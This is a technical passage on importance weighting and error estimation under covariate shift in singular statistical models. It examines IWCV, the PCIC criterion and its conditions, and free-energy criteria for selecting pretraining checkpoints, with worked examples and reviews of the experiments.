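Early experiments suggested that weights have little effect on large networks. In a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, described by Gogolashvili and colleagues, class-dependent weights affected deep classifiers early in training, but the effect faded once the networks had separated the classes. In 2021 Xu and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation. When a model can separate the training data perfectly, weighting the examples in common loss functions changes how fast gradient descent converges but not the solution it approaches.

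If every weight is positive, reweighting does not change which parameters fit the sample perfectly, because a network that can drive the loss on each example to zero can do so whatever the weights are. For common losses, the weights also do not affect which of those parameters gradient descent ends up selecting. This concerns a single trained network. In a posterior, the weights still change how much probability each nearly optimal parameter gets.

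Recent work examines when weighting does help. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models respond less to loss weights, and that changing the form of the loss can overcome this. It studies retraining only a network's last layer when there are more examples than parameters to fit. The loss then cannot reach zero on every example, so the weights still matter. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) examines the early phase of training that Byrd and Lipton noticed.

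In direct tests, the gains from reweighting are often small. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples in their input, and reweighted the training tasks so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Reweighting helped somewhat when the tasks came from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t), mostly on test tasks far from typical training tasks. It had almost no effect when the tasks came from a generalized normal distribution.

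Other work reports more success. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe methods that re-estimate the weights throughout training, and report that these perform strongly on large modern datasets. The existing version solves an optimization problem for every small batch of data. Theirs instead starts from the previous weights and makes a few updates that need little computation. Jiao and colleagues compared four variants of their method on six datasets, and the variant with both a learned representation and weights had the highest mean accuracy. Both groups tested their own methods, and neither set of results settles whether weighting helps a very large network trained until it fits all its data.

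### What is known about weighting in singular models

In a realizable problem, if the density ratio lies between two positive constants, the weighted loss lies between two constant multiples of K0. By the earlier volume argument, weighting then leaves λ and m unchanged for every τ.

If the ratio takes only the values 0 and M, one can calculate the error without a new theorem. Full weighting discards all examples outside the test region and multiplies the log-likelihood of the others by M. If one leaves out the factor M, which would only make the posterior too narrow, what remains is ordinary Bayesian learning from about n/M examples drawn from q1. The standard law then gives

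G1(n) ≈ Mλ₁/n,

where λ₁ is the learning coefficient of K1. For the hidden unit with pure-noise output and test inputs from the inner half of the interval, K1 = a²(1/2 − b)³/6. The power of 3 makes λ₁ = 1/3, compared with λ = 1/2 for K0. If the law holds for this unit, whose output is not analytic in b, the test error after discarding is about 0.67/n. The estimate for the unweighted posterior was 0.09/n. So weighting lowers the learning coefficient here and still makes the test error about seven times larger.

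A more general argument covers every realizable model, singular or not. Suppose that the true parameter is itself a random draw from the prior φ. For any prediction rule g(y|x,Dₙ), the average divergence at input x exceeds that of the ordinary Bayesian prediction by

E[ KL( p(y|x,Dₙ) ‖ g(y|x,Dₙ) ) ] ≥ 0.

Therefore, no weighted posterior can beat the ordinary one on average over the prior at any test input, even one that training never covered. But a weighted posterior may still do better for a particular true rule. The hidden unit is singular only when its true output is pure noise, and the uniform prior gives that rule probability zero, so the singular case doesn't affect the average.

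There appears to be no theorem that gives the error of a general weighted posterior in a singular model. The proof of the λ/n law starts from the fact that adding an example multiplies the marginal likelihood by the predicted probability of that example. With weights, the factor becomes the posterior average of p(y|x,w)^(ρ(x)^τ), which is not a predicted probability unless the weight is 1.

The noise-free calculation fails as well. For y = a·x₂ + noise with a rare x₂, the weighted version gives a test error of 1/(2n), but the actual error is about 1/(2nε). The calculation assumes that the posterior is as wide as the actual scatter of the estimates, which is no longer true after weighting.

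If a singular model is also misspecified and M is finite, the weighted posterior with τ = 1 concentrates on the parameters with the lowest K1, by the law of large numbers. How fast its error approaches that minimum is still an open question. However, PCIC, the posterior covariance criterion, can estimate the error of a weighted posterior from the training data, even in singular models.

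## Can the error under shift be estimated from training data?

Under covariate shift, all the labelled examples come from q0, but the goal is to estimate the error on q1. If the training inputs cover the test inputs and the density ratio ρ(x) = q1(x)/q0(x) is available, weighting the examples by ρ(x) can correct the estimate. Importance-weighted cross-validation does this but refits the model many times. PCIC, the posterior covariance information criterion, extends WAIC to weighted posteriors and needs only one set of posterior samples. Neither method can estimate the error on inputs that never occur in training.

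### Why WAIC fails

WAIC is the log loss on the training examples plus a penalty, the posterior variance of each example's log-likelihood. Both terms weight every training example by 1/n, so both converge to averages over the training distribution q0.

In the earlier cubic example with the inner-half shift, WAIC for large samples is about 0.034 lower for the unweighted fit (slope 0.6) than for the fully weighted one (slope 0.15), although the weighted fit has the lower test loss. Minimizing WAIC would therefore select the worse fit, however large the sample.

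Weighting the posterior adds another error, because WAIC's penalty assumes that each example entered the posterior with weight 1. In the one-slope model y = wx + noise, with test inputs from the outer half of the interval and full weighting (τ = 1), WAIC exceeds the true rule's loss on the sample by 0.14/n on average. The actual error is 0.57/n on q0 and 1/n on q1, so here WAIC underestimates even the loss on the training distribution.

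### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the validation losses. In the leave-one-out version, one fits the model n times, each time leaving out one example, and computes

IWCV = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(xⱼ) × (loss at example j of the fit without example j).

The fit without example j is independent of example j, so we can hold that fit fixed while averaging over xⱼ. The loss at x then has weight q0(x)ρ(x), which equals q1(x). Each term's expected value is therefore the expected test loss of a fit to n − 1 examples. For the log loss this is S1 + G1(n − 1), where S1 is the true rule's average loss on test inputs.

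The proof places no condition on the loss function, the model or the learning method. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that it covers models in which different parameters give the same predictions, such as multilayer networks and mixtures of normal distributions. Unlike the λ/n law, the result does not rely on large-sample theory.

They tested the method by fitting a straight line to a sinc curve, a wave that gets smaller on either side of a central peak. The 150 training inputs were normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2, and the test inputs were normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1/4. Ten-fold cross-validation chose the exponent τ of the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted validation losses and 0.356 with ordinary ones. Choosing τ to minimize the test error itself gave 0.069.

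The gains were smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues classified brain signals that drifted between the training and test sessions, using 14 data sets from five people. Weighted cross-validation gave lower error than ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and the same error on the other eleven.

With ten folds and eleven values of τ, each candidate needs 110 fits, and for a Bayesian model each fit requires sampling from a new posterior.

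The estimate also varies more from sample to sample than an unweighted one. Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased estimate may still select models poorly. In the cubic example, full weighting gives the lower average test error once n exceeds about 100. By a normal approximation, however, IWCV ranks the weighted fit above the unweighted one in only about 80% of samples at n = 500, and in 98% at n = 2,000.

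When many inputs shift, the estimate can be useless even if the fit is excellent. In the earlier regression with 20 shifted inputs, only about one training example in a million has a nonzero weight. A sample of a million examples therefore has a 39% chance of containing none from the test region, in which case IWCV is exactly zero for every model, including the accurate unweighted fit.

### PCIC

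Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, start from a general posterior in which a score sᵢ(w) replaces the log-likelihood of example i:

posterior ∝ φ(w) exp( Σᵢ sᵢ(w) ).

Write pᵢ(w) for p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w), and let vᵢ be the weight of example i in the evaluation. With E_w, Var_w and Cov_w taken over this posterior, the criterion is

PCIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ log E_w[pᵢ] + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ Cov_w[ log pᵢ, sᵢ ].

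The penalty measures how strongly the score used in training varies together with the log-likelihood used in evaluation. For covariate shift, vᵢ = ρ(xᵢ) and sᵢ = ρ(xᵢ)^τ log pᵢ, which gives

PCIC = −(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ) log E_w[pᵢ] + (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ)^(1+τ) Var_w[log pᵢ].

If every density ratio is 1, PCIC is the same as WAIC. If τ = 0, the posterior is the ordinary one, and PCIC multiplies each example's contribution to WAIC by its density ratio.

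A short calculation connects the formula to leave-one-out cross-validation. Let aᵢ = ρ(xᵢ)^τ. Removing example i from the weighted posterior divides the posterior by pᵢ raised to the power aᵢ, so the prediction from the remaining examples gives yᵢ the probability

E_w[ pᵢ^(1−aᵢ) ] / E_w[ pᵢ^(−aᵢ) ].

When log pᵢ varies little over the posterior, log E_w[pᵢ^c] is approximately c times the mean of log pᵢ plus c²/2 times its variance. Using this for both expectations gives a leave-one-out loss of about

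−log E_w[pᵢ] + aᵢ Var_w[log pᵢ].

Multiplying by ρ(xᵢ) and averaging gives PCIC, so PCIC approximates importance-weighted leave-one-out cross-validation without refitting. It shares the sampling noise described above.

The computation has four steps:

1. Choose τ and draw samples of w from the weighted posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method.
2. Compute log pᵢ for every training example at every sampled w.
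3. For each example, take the logarithm of the average pᵢ and the variance of log pᵢ.
4. Multiply the logarithm by −ρ(xᵢ) and the variance by ρ(xᵢ)^(1+τ), add them, and average over the examples.

Each value of τ needs its own posterior samples, so comparing three values takes three runs, while exact leave-one-out would take 3n. With τ = 0, the same samples can be used for every test distribution that the training data cover, because only the weights in step 4 change.

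The table gives the leading terms for the one-slope model with training inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The PCIC columns give values relative to the weighted loss of the true rule on the sample.

| Test inputs | τ | Actual test error | WAIC excess | PCIC: loss term | PCIC: penalty | PCIC excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer half | 0 | 0.875/n | 0.5/n | −0.875/n | 1.75/n | 0.875/n |
| Outer half | 1 | 1/n | 0.14/n | −1/n | 2/n | 1/n |
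| Inner half | 0 | 0.125/n | 0.5/n | −0.125/n | 0.25/n | 0.125/n |
| Inner half | 1 | 1/n | 7/n | −1/n | 2/n | 1/n |

The average PCIC excess equals the test error in all four cases. WAIC gives the wrong value in all four, and for the outer half it also ranks the two values of τ in the wrong order.

### The theorem and its proof

Let G be the expected log loss of the weighted Bayesian prediction on test inputs, for a given training sample. Under eight conditions, Iba and Yano prove that

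E[G] − E[PCIC] = o(1/n),

with the average taken over training samples. The result covers singular models. A precision of o(1/n) is what the task requires, because the part of the loss that depends on learning is itself of order 1/n.

The proof compares the test loss with the weighted loss on the training sample. It first applies Hironaka's resolution of singularities to the training objective. In the resolved coordinates, the weighted posterior has a known limiting form. The posterior concentrates where the training objective is within about 1/n of its optimum, and there the log-likelihood of any single example differs from its optimal value by about 1/√n.

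Both losses then equal the posterior mean of the log loss minus half its posterior variance, up to a remainder of order n^(−3/2). The variance terms agree on average up to o(1/n), so any larger average gap between the losses must come from the means.

The mean loss is too low on the training sample because the same noise that lowers the loss there also shaped the posterior. To measure this effect, Iba and Yano use an identity due to Charles Stein. If N1 and N2 are jointly normal and F is differentiable, then

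Cov(F(N1), N2) = Cov(N1, N2) E[F′(N1)].

Here N1 is the noise in the training objective, N2 is the noise in the evaluation loss, and F is a posterior average as a function of N1. Differentiating F with respect to N1 gives a posterior covariance, which becomes the penalty in PCIC. If training and evaluation use the same log-likelihood, N1 and N2 are the same and the covariance becomes the variance in WAIC.

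### Do the conditions hold?

Three of the conditions restrict the shift.

**Equal optimal sets (C1).** The parameters that are best for the weighted training objective must also be best for the test loss. This holds in a realizable problem if the ratio is positive on all training inputs. In a misspecified model it generally fails unless τ = 1, as in the earlier example with y = x + 0.1x³, where the best slope changed with τ. Iba and Yano's statement that the condition holds whenever the weights do not depend on the parameter is therefore too broad.

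C1 therefore excludes a main use of the criterion, choosing τ when the model is wrong. However, the conclusion seems to hold without C1. In a regular model, one can calculate the gap between test and training loss directly as Tr(H⁻¹J)/n, where H is the curvature of the weighted training objective at its optimum and J is the training average of ρ^(1+τ) times the outer product of the log-likelihood's gradient with itself. The PCIC penalty tends to the same value, whether or not the training optimum also minimizes the test loss.

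The leave-one-out calculation suggests the same for singular models, since it doesn't involve the best parameter for the test distribution. It requires bounded weights and a posterior over which each log pᵢ varies little. The calculation is not a proof, and it breaks down when the posterior mixes rules with clearly different predictions, like the two mirror-image sigmoids discussed earlier.

**The same form after resolution (C2).** The training objective and the test loss must have the same exponents in the resolved coordinates. Iba and Yano concede that this looks somewhat restrictive, but consider it mild for weighted inference. In a realizable problem where the density ratio lies between two positive constants, each loss is at most a constant multiple of the other, so the exponents agree. If the ratio is zero on some training inputs, they can differ. For the hidden unit y = a·max(0, x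 − b) + noise with the inner-half shift, the test loss K1 contains the factor (1/2 − b)³, which is zero at b = 1/2, while the training loss K0 contains (1 − b)³, which is nonzero there.

**Bounded weights (C5).** The weights must have a finite upper limit and a lower limit above zero. The lower limit appears to matter less. The earlier model with the term c·max(0, x − 1), training inputs up to 2 and test inputs between −1 and 1 violates the lower limit, since every training input outside the test range has weight zero. With τ = 0 it also violates C1 and C2, because the test loss does not depend on c. The model is an ordinary linear regression in the slope ab and c, and direct calculation shows that PCIC still gives the correct test error on average, 0.21/n above the true rule's loss.

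PCIC becomes unreliable when the upper limit is violated. In the earlier example of the line y = wx + noise with training variance 1 and test variance 4, the unweighted fit has a small test error, but its PCIC has infinite variance because the training average of ρ² is infinite. In a training sample of 100, typically only one input lies beyond ±2.6, while about a fifth of the test inputs do. A few inputs with very large weights have to make up the difference, and most training samples do not contain them. The training sample therefore gives no reliable way to confirm that the test error is small.

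### Missing inputs

Like weighted training, both methods break down if some test inputs never occur in training.

Consider again the model

y = abx + c·max(0, x − 1) + noise

with training inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and test inputs uniform between 0 and 2. The true value of c is zero. The ratio is 1 on training inputs above 0 and zero on those below. PCIC is therefore about half the average loss on inputs between 0 and 1, or about 0.71 with unit noise. The other half of the test distribution contributes nothing. On that half the prediction depends on the prior for c. If this prior is normal with standard deviation 1, the test error tends to 0.012 nats, and with standard deviation 10 it tends to 0.51. PCIC is the same in both cases.

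The average of ρ over the training distribution is the share of the test distribution that the training data cover. In this example it is 1/2 instead of 1, which reveals the missing coverage. But rescaling the weights to average 1, a common step when estimating the ratio from data, removes this sign. PCIC would then be about 1.42, a plausible loss for a model with unit noise.

The problem is worse for the earlier model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂ + noise, where x₂ is always zero in training. Every weight is zero, so PCIC is zero too. Someone who compared only the distributions of x₁ would set every weight to 1 and get WAIC, whose average excess is about 0.25/n, but the actual test error approaches a limit of at least 0.036 nats as n grows.

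### The two PCIC experiments

Iba and Yano tested the criterion on data from a sinc curve with noise of standard deviation 0.25. They drew 50 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 50 test inputs from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. They treated the density ratio as known. The ratio never exceeds about 3.8, and with full weights the effective sample size is about 18 of the 50 examples.

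The first experiment used a straight line with an intercept, a regular model whose weighted posterior can be computed exactly. τ ranged from 0.01 to 2 in steps of 0.01. PCIC stayed close to the test loss over this range and showed the trade-off between bias and variance in the choice of τ. WAIC did not follow the changes in test loss, and it selected a different line from the one with the lowest PCIC.

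In the second experiment, the model was a single hidden unit with four parameters,

y = θ₁ max(0, θ₂ + θ₃x) + θ₄ + noise,

which is singular. The sampled posteriors were clearly not bell-shaped. Iba and Yano compared τ = 0, 1/2 and 1. Choosing τ by PCIC gave test losses whose mean and median were very close to those of the best available choice, and closer than the results of choosing by WAIC.

Neither experiment satisfies the theorem's conditions. Both models are misspecified, so C1 is in doubt for every τ other than 1. The ratio falls towards zero for inputs far from 0.5, so the weights have no positive lower bound. The proof also requires the hidden unit to be analytic in its parameters, which it is not. The good results therefore suggest that PCIC works under broader conditions than the theorem covers. However, they come from a single target curve with one-dimensional inputs, a moderate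 shift and a known ratio, and they do not test how the criterion behaves with large weights.

Iba and Yano also applied PCIC to causal inference, where the weights are the inverse probabilities of receiving a treatment. In a linear regression with 50 individuals and six treatments, PCIC almost matched an existing criterion derived analytically for this kind of problem.

### Later extensions

Iba and Yano (2022), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Arbitrary Loss Functions*, replaced the log loss in the evaluation by any loss ν, such as squared error or the rate of misclassification. For a parameter drawn at random from the posterior, the weighted estimate is

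(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ E_w[νᵢ] − (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ Cov_w[νᵢ, sᵢ],

where νᵢ(w) is the loss at example i.

The proof lowers the weight of one example in the posterior from 1 to 0 and expands the resulting loss. The first derivative of a posterior average with respect to that weight is a posterior covariance, and the remainder is a third-order posterior moment. The theorem does not require equal optimal sets, which supports the argument above about C1. However, it covers only the unweighted case, and it bounds the bias relative to the expected loss, not 1/n. With noisy outputs the expected loss does not shrink to zero, so the formal guarantee is weaker than that of the 2021 theorem.

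The 2022 experiments, which involved no shift, compared PCIC with importance-sampling cross-validation. Both methods avoid refitting, but importance-sampling cross-validation reweights the posterior samples to approximate removing each example, and one influential example can make those weights unstable. In a regression with 49 inputs between 0.01 and 0.49 and a single input at R, the two methods performed similarly on squared error for R up to 3, and PCIC had the smaller bias from R = 4 onwards. This matters for weighted posteriors because a large density ratio can make an example influential even if its input is not extreme.

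The more recent *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) estimates a different quantity. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate from held-out errors. It places a posterior on the distribution of test scores instead of on a model's parameters, and accounts for covariate shift through the density ratio. It also reserves some probability for the unseen test point and assigns that point the worst possible loss. PCIC has no such allowance, and it can greatly underestimate the test loss when a sample happens to lack the heavily weighted inputs.

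## Does low complexity in pretraining predict success on a new task?

The methods so far use one training dataset and predict on shifted inputs. Many developers instead train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training it on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). Different pretraining runs produce different sets of weights, called checkpoints, and a developer often has to pick one before knowing the task. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose choosing the checkpoint with the lowest free energy on the pretraining data. Among checkpoints that fit that data equally well, the one with the lowest learning coefficient has the lowest free energy.

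### Free energy around a checkpoint

Munn and Wei split a network into a body, which turns an input into features, and a head, a final linear layer that turns the features into a prediction. Let ŵ be a checkpoint, which they take to be a local minimum of the pretraining loss K0. Its neighbourhood B contains the weights whose body lies within a fixed distance of the checkpoint's body and whose head is the same. Suppose that the new task comes with N labelled examples, and let K1 be the loss on that task. The downstream free energy of the checkpoint is

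F1(ŵ) = −log ∫_B exp(−N K1(w)) φ(w) dw.

It is low when many weights near ŵ do well on the new task. For large N, apart from terms of order log log N,

F1(ŵ) ≈ N K1(w₁) + λ₁ log N,

where w₁ is the best weight vector for the new task within B and λ₁ is the local learning coefficient of K1.

Computing F1 requires data from the new task. The pretraining free energy replaces K1 with the loss K̂0 on the n pretraining examples:

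F0(ŵ) = −log ∫_B exp(−nβ K̂0(w)) φ(w) dw.

Its average is about nβK0(ŵ) + λ₀ log n, where λ₀ is the local learning coefficient of K0 and β > 0 sets how much the fit counts relative to the complexity.

### The bound and its proof

The new task may change the rule as well as the inputs, so write r0(y|x) and r1(y|x) for the old and new rules. Munn and Wei define M as the largest ratio of the joint densities, q1(x)r1(y|x) / q0(x)r0(y|x). If the rule stays the same, this is the M of the earlier sections. Their Proposition 5.1 assumes that M is finite, that λ₁ ≤ λ₀, and that the neighbourhood is small enough for its best pretraining weights to be a local minimum of K0. It then states that

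K1(w₁) + λ₁ (log N)/N ≤ M K0(ŵ) + D + λ₀ (log N)/N,

where D is the average divergence between the two rules on the new inputs:

D = ∫ q1(x) ∫ r1(y|x) log [ r1(y|x) / r0(y|x) ] dy dx.

The left side is F1/N to leading order. On the right, D is the same for every checkpoint, so only K0 and λ₀ affect the ranking.

The proof has three steps:

1. The checkpoint ŵ lies in B, and w₁ is the best point in B for the new task, so K1(w₁) ≤ K1(ŵ).
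2. The log-ratio log[r1/p] equals log[r0/p] + log[r1/r0]. Averaging both sides over the new task gives K1(ŵ) = E1[log(r0/p)] + D.
3. The density-ratio step from the earlier proof of G1(n) ≤ M·G0(n) gives E1[log(r0/p)] ≤ M K0(ŵ). Adding the complexity terms, with λ₁ ≤ λ₀, completes the bound.

Step 3 works under pure covariate shift because averaging over y first leaves a divergence at each input, which is never negative. It can fail when the rule changes, because the log-ratio is then negative for some outputs, and the density ratio can be small for those same outputs. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.5 in pretraining and 0.9 in the new task, and the checkpoint predicts 0.49. Then K1 is 0.384, but M K0 + D is only 0.368. Adding M√(K0/2) to the bound makes it hold again. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the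 square root of half their divergence. The added term is larger than M K0 whenever K0 is below 0.5, so the pretraining loss matters more when the rule changes than the proposition suggests.

### When is the downstream coefficient no larger?

Under pure covariate shift, if M is finite and the checkpoint has zero loss, then λ₁ ≤ λ₀ because K1(w) ≤ M K0(w) for every w. By one half of the earlier volume argument for bounded density ratios, this inequality implies that the volume of parameters near ŵ with K1 below t shrinks no faster than t^λ₀, up to logarithms.

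Munn and Wei write that the two coefficients are equal under covariate shift, but a finite M does not guarantee this. In the earlier model with the term c·max(0, x − 1), narrowing the inputs from ±2 to ±1 gives M = 2 and lowers the coefficient from 1 to 1/2.

If the checkpoint's loss is above zero, even λ₁ ≤ λ₀ can fail. In one example, the model is y = ab²x + noise, the true rule is y = x³ − 0.6x + noise, and the pretraining inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. The best slope is zero, so the checkpoint a = b = 0 is optimal, and it has λ₀ = 1/4. On the inner half of the interval, the best slope is −0.45. If the neighbourhood is large enough to include weights with ab² = −0.45, then λ₁ = 1/2, even though M is only 2.

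### Trading fit against complexity

Multiplying the right side of the bound by N and dropping D leaves the score

M N K0(ŵ) + λ₀ log N.

Munn and Wei's strategy picks the checkpoint with the lowest score. A checkpoint with a higher pretraining loss can win if it is simple enough. This happens when

N / log N < (difference in λ₀) / (M × difference in K0).

Suppose checkpoint A has a loss of 0.02 nats and λ₀ = 50, and checkpoint B has a loss of 0.03 nats and λ₀ = 30. The right side is then 2,000/M.

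| M | The strategy picks the simpler checkpoint B when N is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 19,800 |
| 10 | about 1,460 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 | never |

The last row is "never" because N/log N is always at least 2.7. When M or N is large, the loss dominates the score. Munn and Wei suggest that this may explain why developers often choose the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss.

However, M is a worst-case number. In the earlier regression with 20 shifted inputs, M was about a million, but the error grew only by a factor of 1.75. Under this strategy, we would ignore complexity there even though the actual shift is mild. Ranking checkpoints by an upper bound can also put them in the wrong order. A checkpoint whose coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2 under the shift can end up better than one whose coefficient stays at 3/4, even though it ranks lower on the pretraining data.

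A further problem exists without any shift. A low free energy is not the same as a low error. By the λ/n law, which Munn and Wei restate in an appendix, a Bayesian learner that fine-tunes on N examples has an expected error of about

K1(w₁) + λ₁/N,

whereas F1/N charges λ₁(log N)/N for complexity. F1/N is therefore an upper bound on the error, and it penalizes complexity log N times too heavily. With M = 1 and N = 10,000, the strategy picks checkpoint B, whose error is 0.033, over checkpoint A, whose error is 0.025. B has the lower error only if N is below 2,000.

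Munn and Wei find that their strategy does not appear to control the Gibbs error, which also includes the singular fluctuation. They acknowledge that they have no direct link between free energy and the performance of ordinary, non-Bayesian fine-tuning.

### The CIFAR-FS experiments

To estimate the pretraining free energy, Munn and Wei use a local version of WBIC, Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion. They sample weights near the checkpoint with the Langevin method of Lau and colleagues, keeping the head fixed, and average n times the training loss over the samples. This average estimates the sum of λ₀ log n and n times the average log loss at the checkpoint.

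This estimate leaves out M and N, which does not matter if all the checkpoints have the same loss, as Munn and Wei assume. If the losses differ, the weight on the loss matters. With about 38,400 pretraining images, a loss difference of 0.001 changes the criterion as much as a difference of 3.6 in λ₀.

CIFAR-FS divides 100 classes of small photographs into 64 for pretraining, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Munn and Wei trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on the 64 pretraining classes and left the validation classes unused. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time, because Lau and colleagues had shown that these settings change the learning coefficient. They then replaced the head with a new random one and fine-tuned for 100 steps, with a much lower learning rate for the body than for the head.

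They fine-tuned in two ways. The full version trained on 80% of the 600 images in each of the 20 test classes. The 5-shot version drew five of the 20 classes at random, trained on five images from each, and averaged the accuracy over 100 such draws.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated free energy and raised accuracy on the new classes. The pretraining loss often fell to about the same value in every run, so it could not be used to distinguish the checkpoints. A VGG-16 network on mini-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, gave similar results.

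Munn and Wei also compared free energy with geometric complexity and neural collapse on 85 checkpoints. Geometric complexity measures how sharply a network's outputs change with its inputs, and neural collapse measures how tightly the features of each class cluster together. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Measure on pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | 5-shot fine-tuning |
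|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

The advantage of free energy is large in the 5-shot case but small enough to be due to chance in the full case. If the 85 checkpoints were independent, a 95% interval around −0.820 would run from about −0.88 to −0.74. They are not fully independent, because they come from 17 settings with five random seeds each.

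The table does not include accuracy on held-out images of the 64 pretraining classes. Lau and colleagues found that the settings that lower the learning coefficient also raise ordinary test accuracy, so choosing networks by free energy may partly be choosing networks that are better in general.

The scale of the weights may also affect the estimates. Munn and Wei note that rescaling a network's weights can change its free energy even when its outputs stay the same. They expect normalization layers or weight decay to prevent this. But they pretrained without weight decay, and batch normalization, which a standard ResNet-18 applies after each convolution, makes the output independent of the scale of the preceding weights. When a network's weights are larger, a neighbourhood of fixed size covers smaller relative changes, which can lower the estimated free energy.

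### Does the bound cover these experiments?

None of the 20 test classes is among the 64 pretraining classes, so every example of the new task has zero probability in pretraining, and M is infinite. Munn and Wei give a similar case: if the pretraining data contain only horses and the new data only cars, the proposition gives no information. They respond by using a pretraining set that is larger and has more classes than the new task. But M is still infinite unless the pretraining classes include the new ones.

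The proposition would cover a network that trains on 100 classes and then fine-tunes on 20 of them. If the images of each class come from the same distribution in both stages and the classes are equally common, M is 5. If each image also clearly belongs to one class, D is zero.

In regression, a finite M is an even stronger condition. If both tasks have normal noise with the same variance, any change in the rule's mean makes M infinite, because the ratio of the two densities is unbounded in y.

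The experiments also differ from the theory in how they treat the head. In the definition of F1, the head keeps its pretraining weights, but the experiments replace it with a new head that has 20 or 5 outputs instead of 64. The correlations are therefore evidence for an empirical pattern that the proposition does not explain.

The pretraining free energy also cannot reflect which features the new task needs. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) find analytically that the scale of a network's initial weights places it in one of four fine-tuning regimes. The regimes differ in how far the network can reuse old features and learn new ones, so they suit different tasks. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers help when the new task relies on a subset of the pretraining features. On this account, the best checkpoint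 depends on the task, but the pretraining free energy ranks checkpoints in the same order for every task.

### Fine-tuning is not the same as leaving the network alone

The N in the term N K1 of the downstream free energy is the number of labelled examples from the new task. A low free energy means that good weights are plentiful near the checkpoint, so learning from these examples should be easy. It doesn't mean that the checkpoint does well on the new task before training on them.

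A checkpoint with lower complexity in pretraining can do worse on a new task, as the earlier model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂ + noise shows. Suppose that in pretraining the output is pure noise and x₂ is always zero. The checkpoints a = 1, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 then both have zero pretraining loss, but λ₀ is 1/4 at the first and 1/2 at the second, so the first has lower pretraining free energy. When x₂ varies in the new task, the first checkpoint has a loss of 0.5 nats without retraining, while the second has no loss.

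Now let a Bayesian learner fine-tune either checkpoint, with a neighbourhood large enough to include both. Since λ₁ is 1/2, the expected error after 100 labelled examples is about 0.005 nats in both cases. Fine-tuning removes the difference that matters for a frozen predictor, a model that nobody updates after training. (M is infinite here and λ₁ is larger than λ₀, so the example also violates both assumptions of the proposition.)

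### A benchmark without retraining

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures computed from training data predict how well frozen networks classify shifted images. They trained thousands of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 using three architectures (a three-layer convolutional network, ResNetV2-32 and Network in Network), then evaluated them on corrupted images and on sequences of slightly perturbed ones. The images keep their labels, but nobody checked that the rule r(y|x) stays the same, so this is covariate shift only in an operational sense.

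The 40 measures fall into six families:

- size and output statistics, such as the number of parameters and the training loss
- norms of the weights and margins between classes
- sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly
- gradient statistics, including how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input
- information criteria, represented by the penalty terms of AIC, TIC and WAIC
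- calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy

Neither the learning coefficient nor the free energy is among them. Sharpness is the most similar to the learning coefficient, because both describe how the loss rises around the trained weights.

In the main test, Nakai and colleagues used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, aiming for a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the shifted images. Normalized regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in its group and 1 if it has the largest. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a cut-off they did not fix in advance, and repeated the analysis without it on 28 groups.

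| Measure used to choose | Regret, training loss ≤ 0.01 | Regret, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input gradient | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| WAIC penalty | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Number of parameters | 0.351 | 0.398 |
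| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

The best measures clearly beat random choice, but the order among them is less certain because their intervals overlap and the ranking changes with the cut-off. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for the best measure runs from 0.084 to 0.188, which includes the value for clean validation accuracy. In the Network in Network models, many measures did no better than chance at ranking networks that differed only in learning rate, though they did better when only weight decay differed.

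A small gap also doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the shifted images, since a network that does badly on both kinds of data has a small gap. Nakai and colleagues note this and limit their conclusions to these image shifts and convolutional networks.

The result for WAIC's penalty is odd. WAIC estimates the loss on q0, so its penalty should work best without a shift. Nakai and colleagues also computed rank correlations between each measure and the accuracy gap, comparing networks that differ in one setting at a time. For the WAIC penalty, the average correlation was −0.08 on clean test images and 0.13 on corrupted ones.

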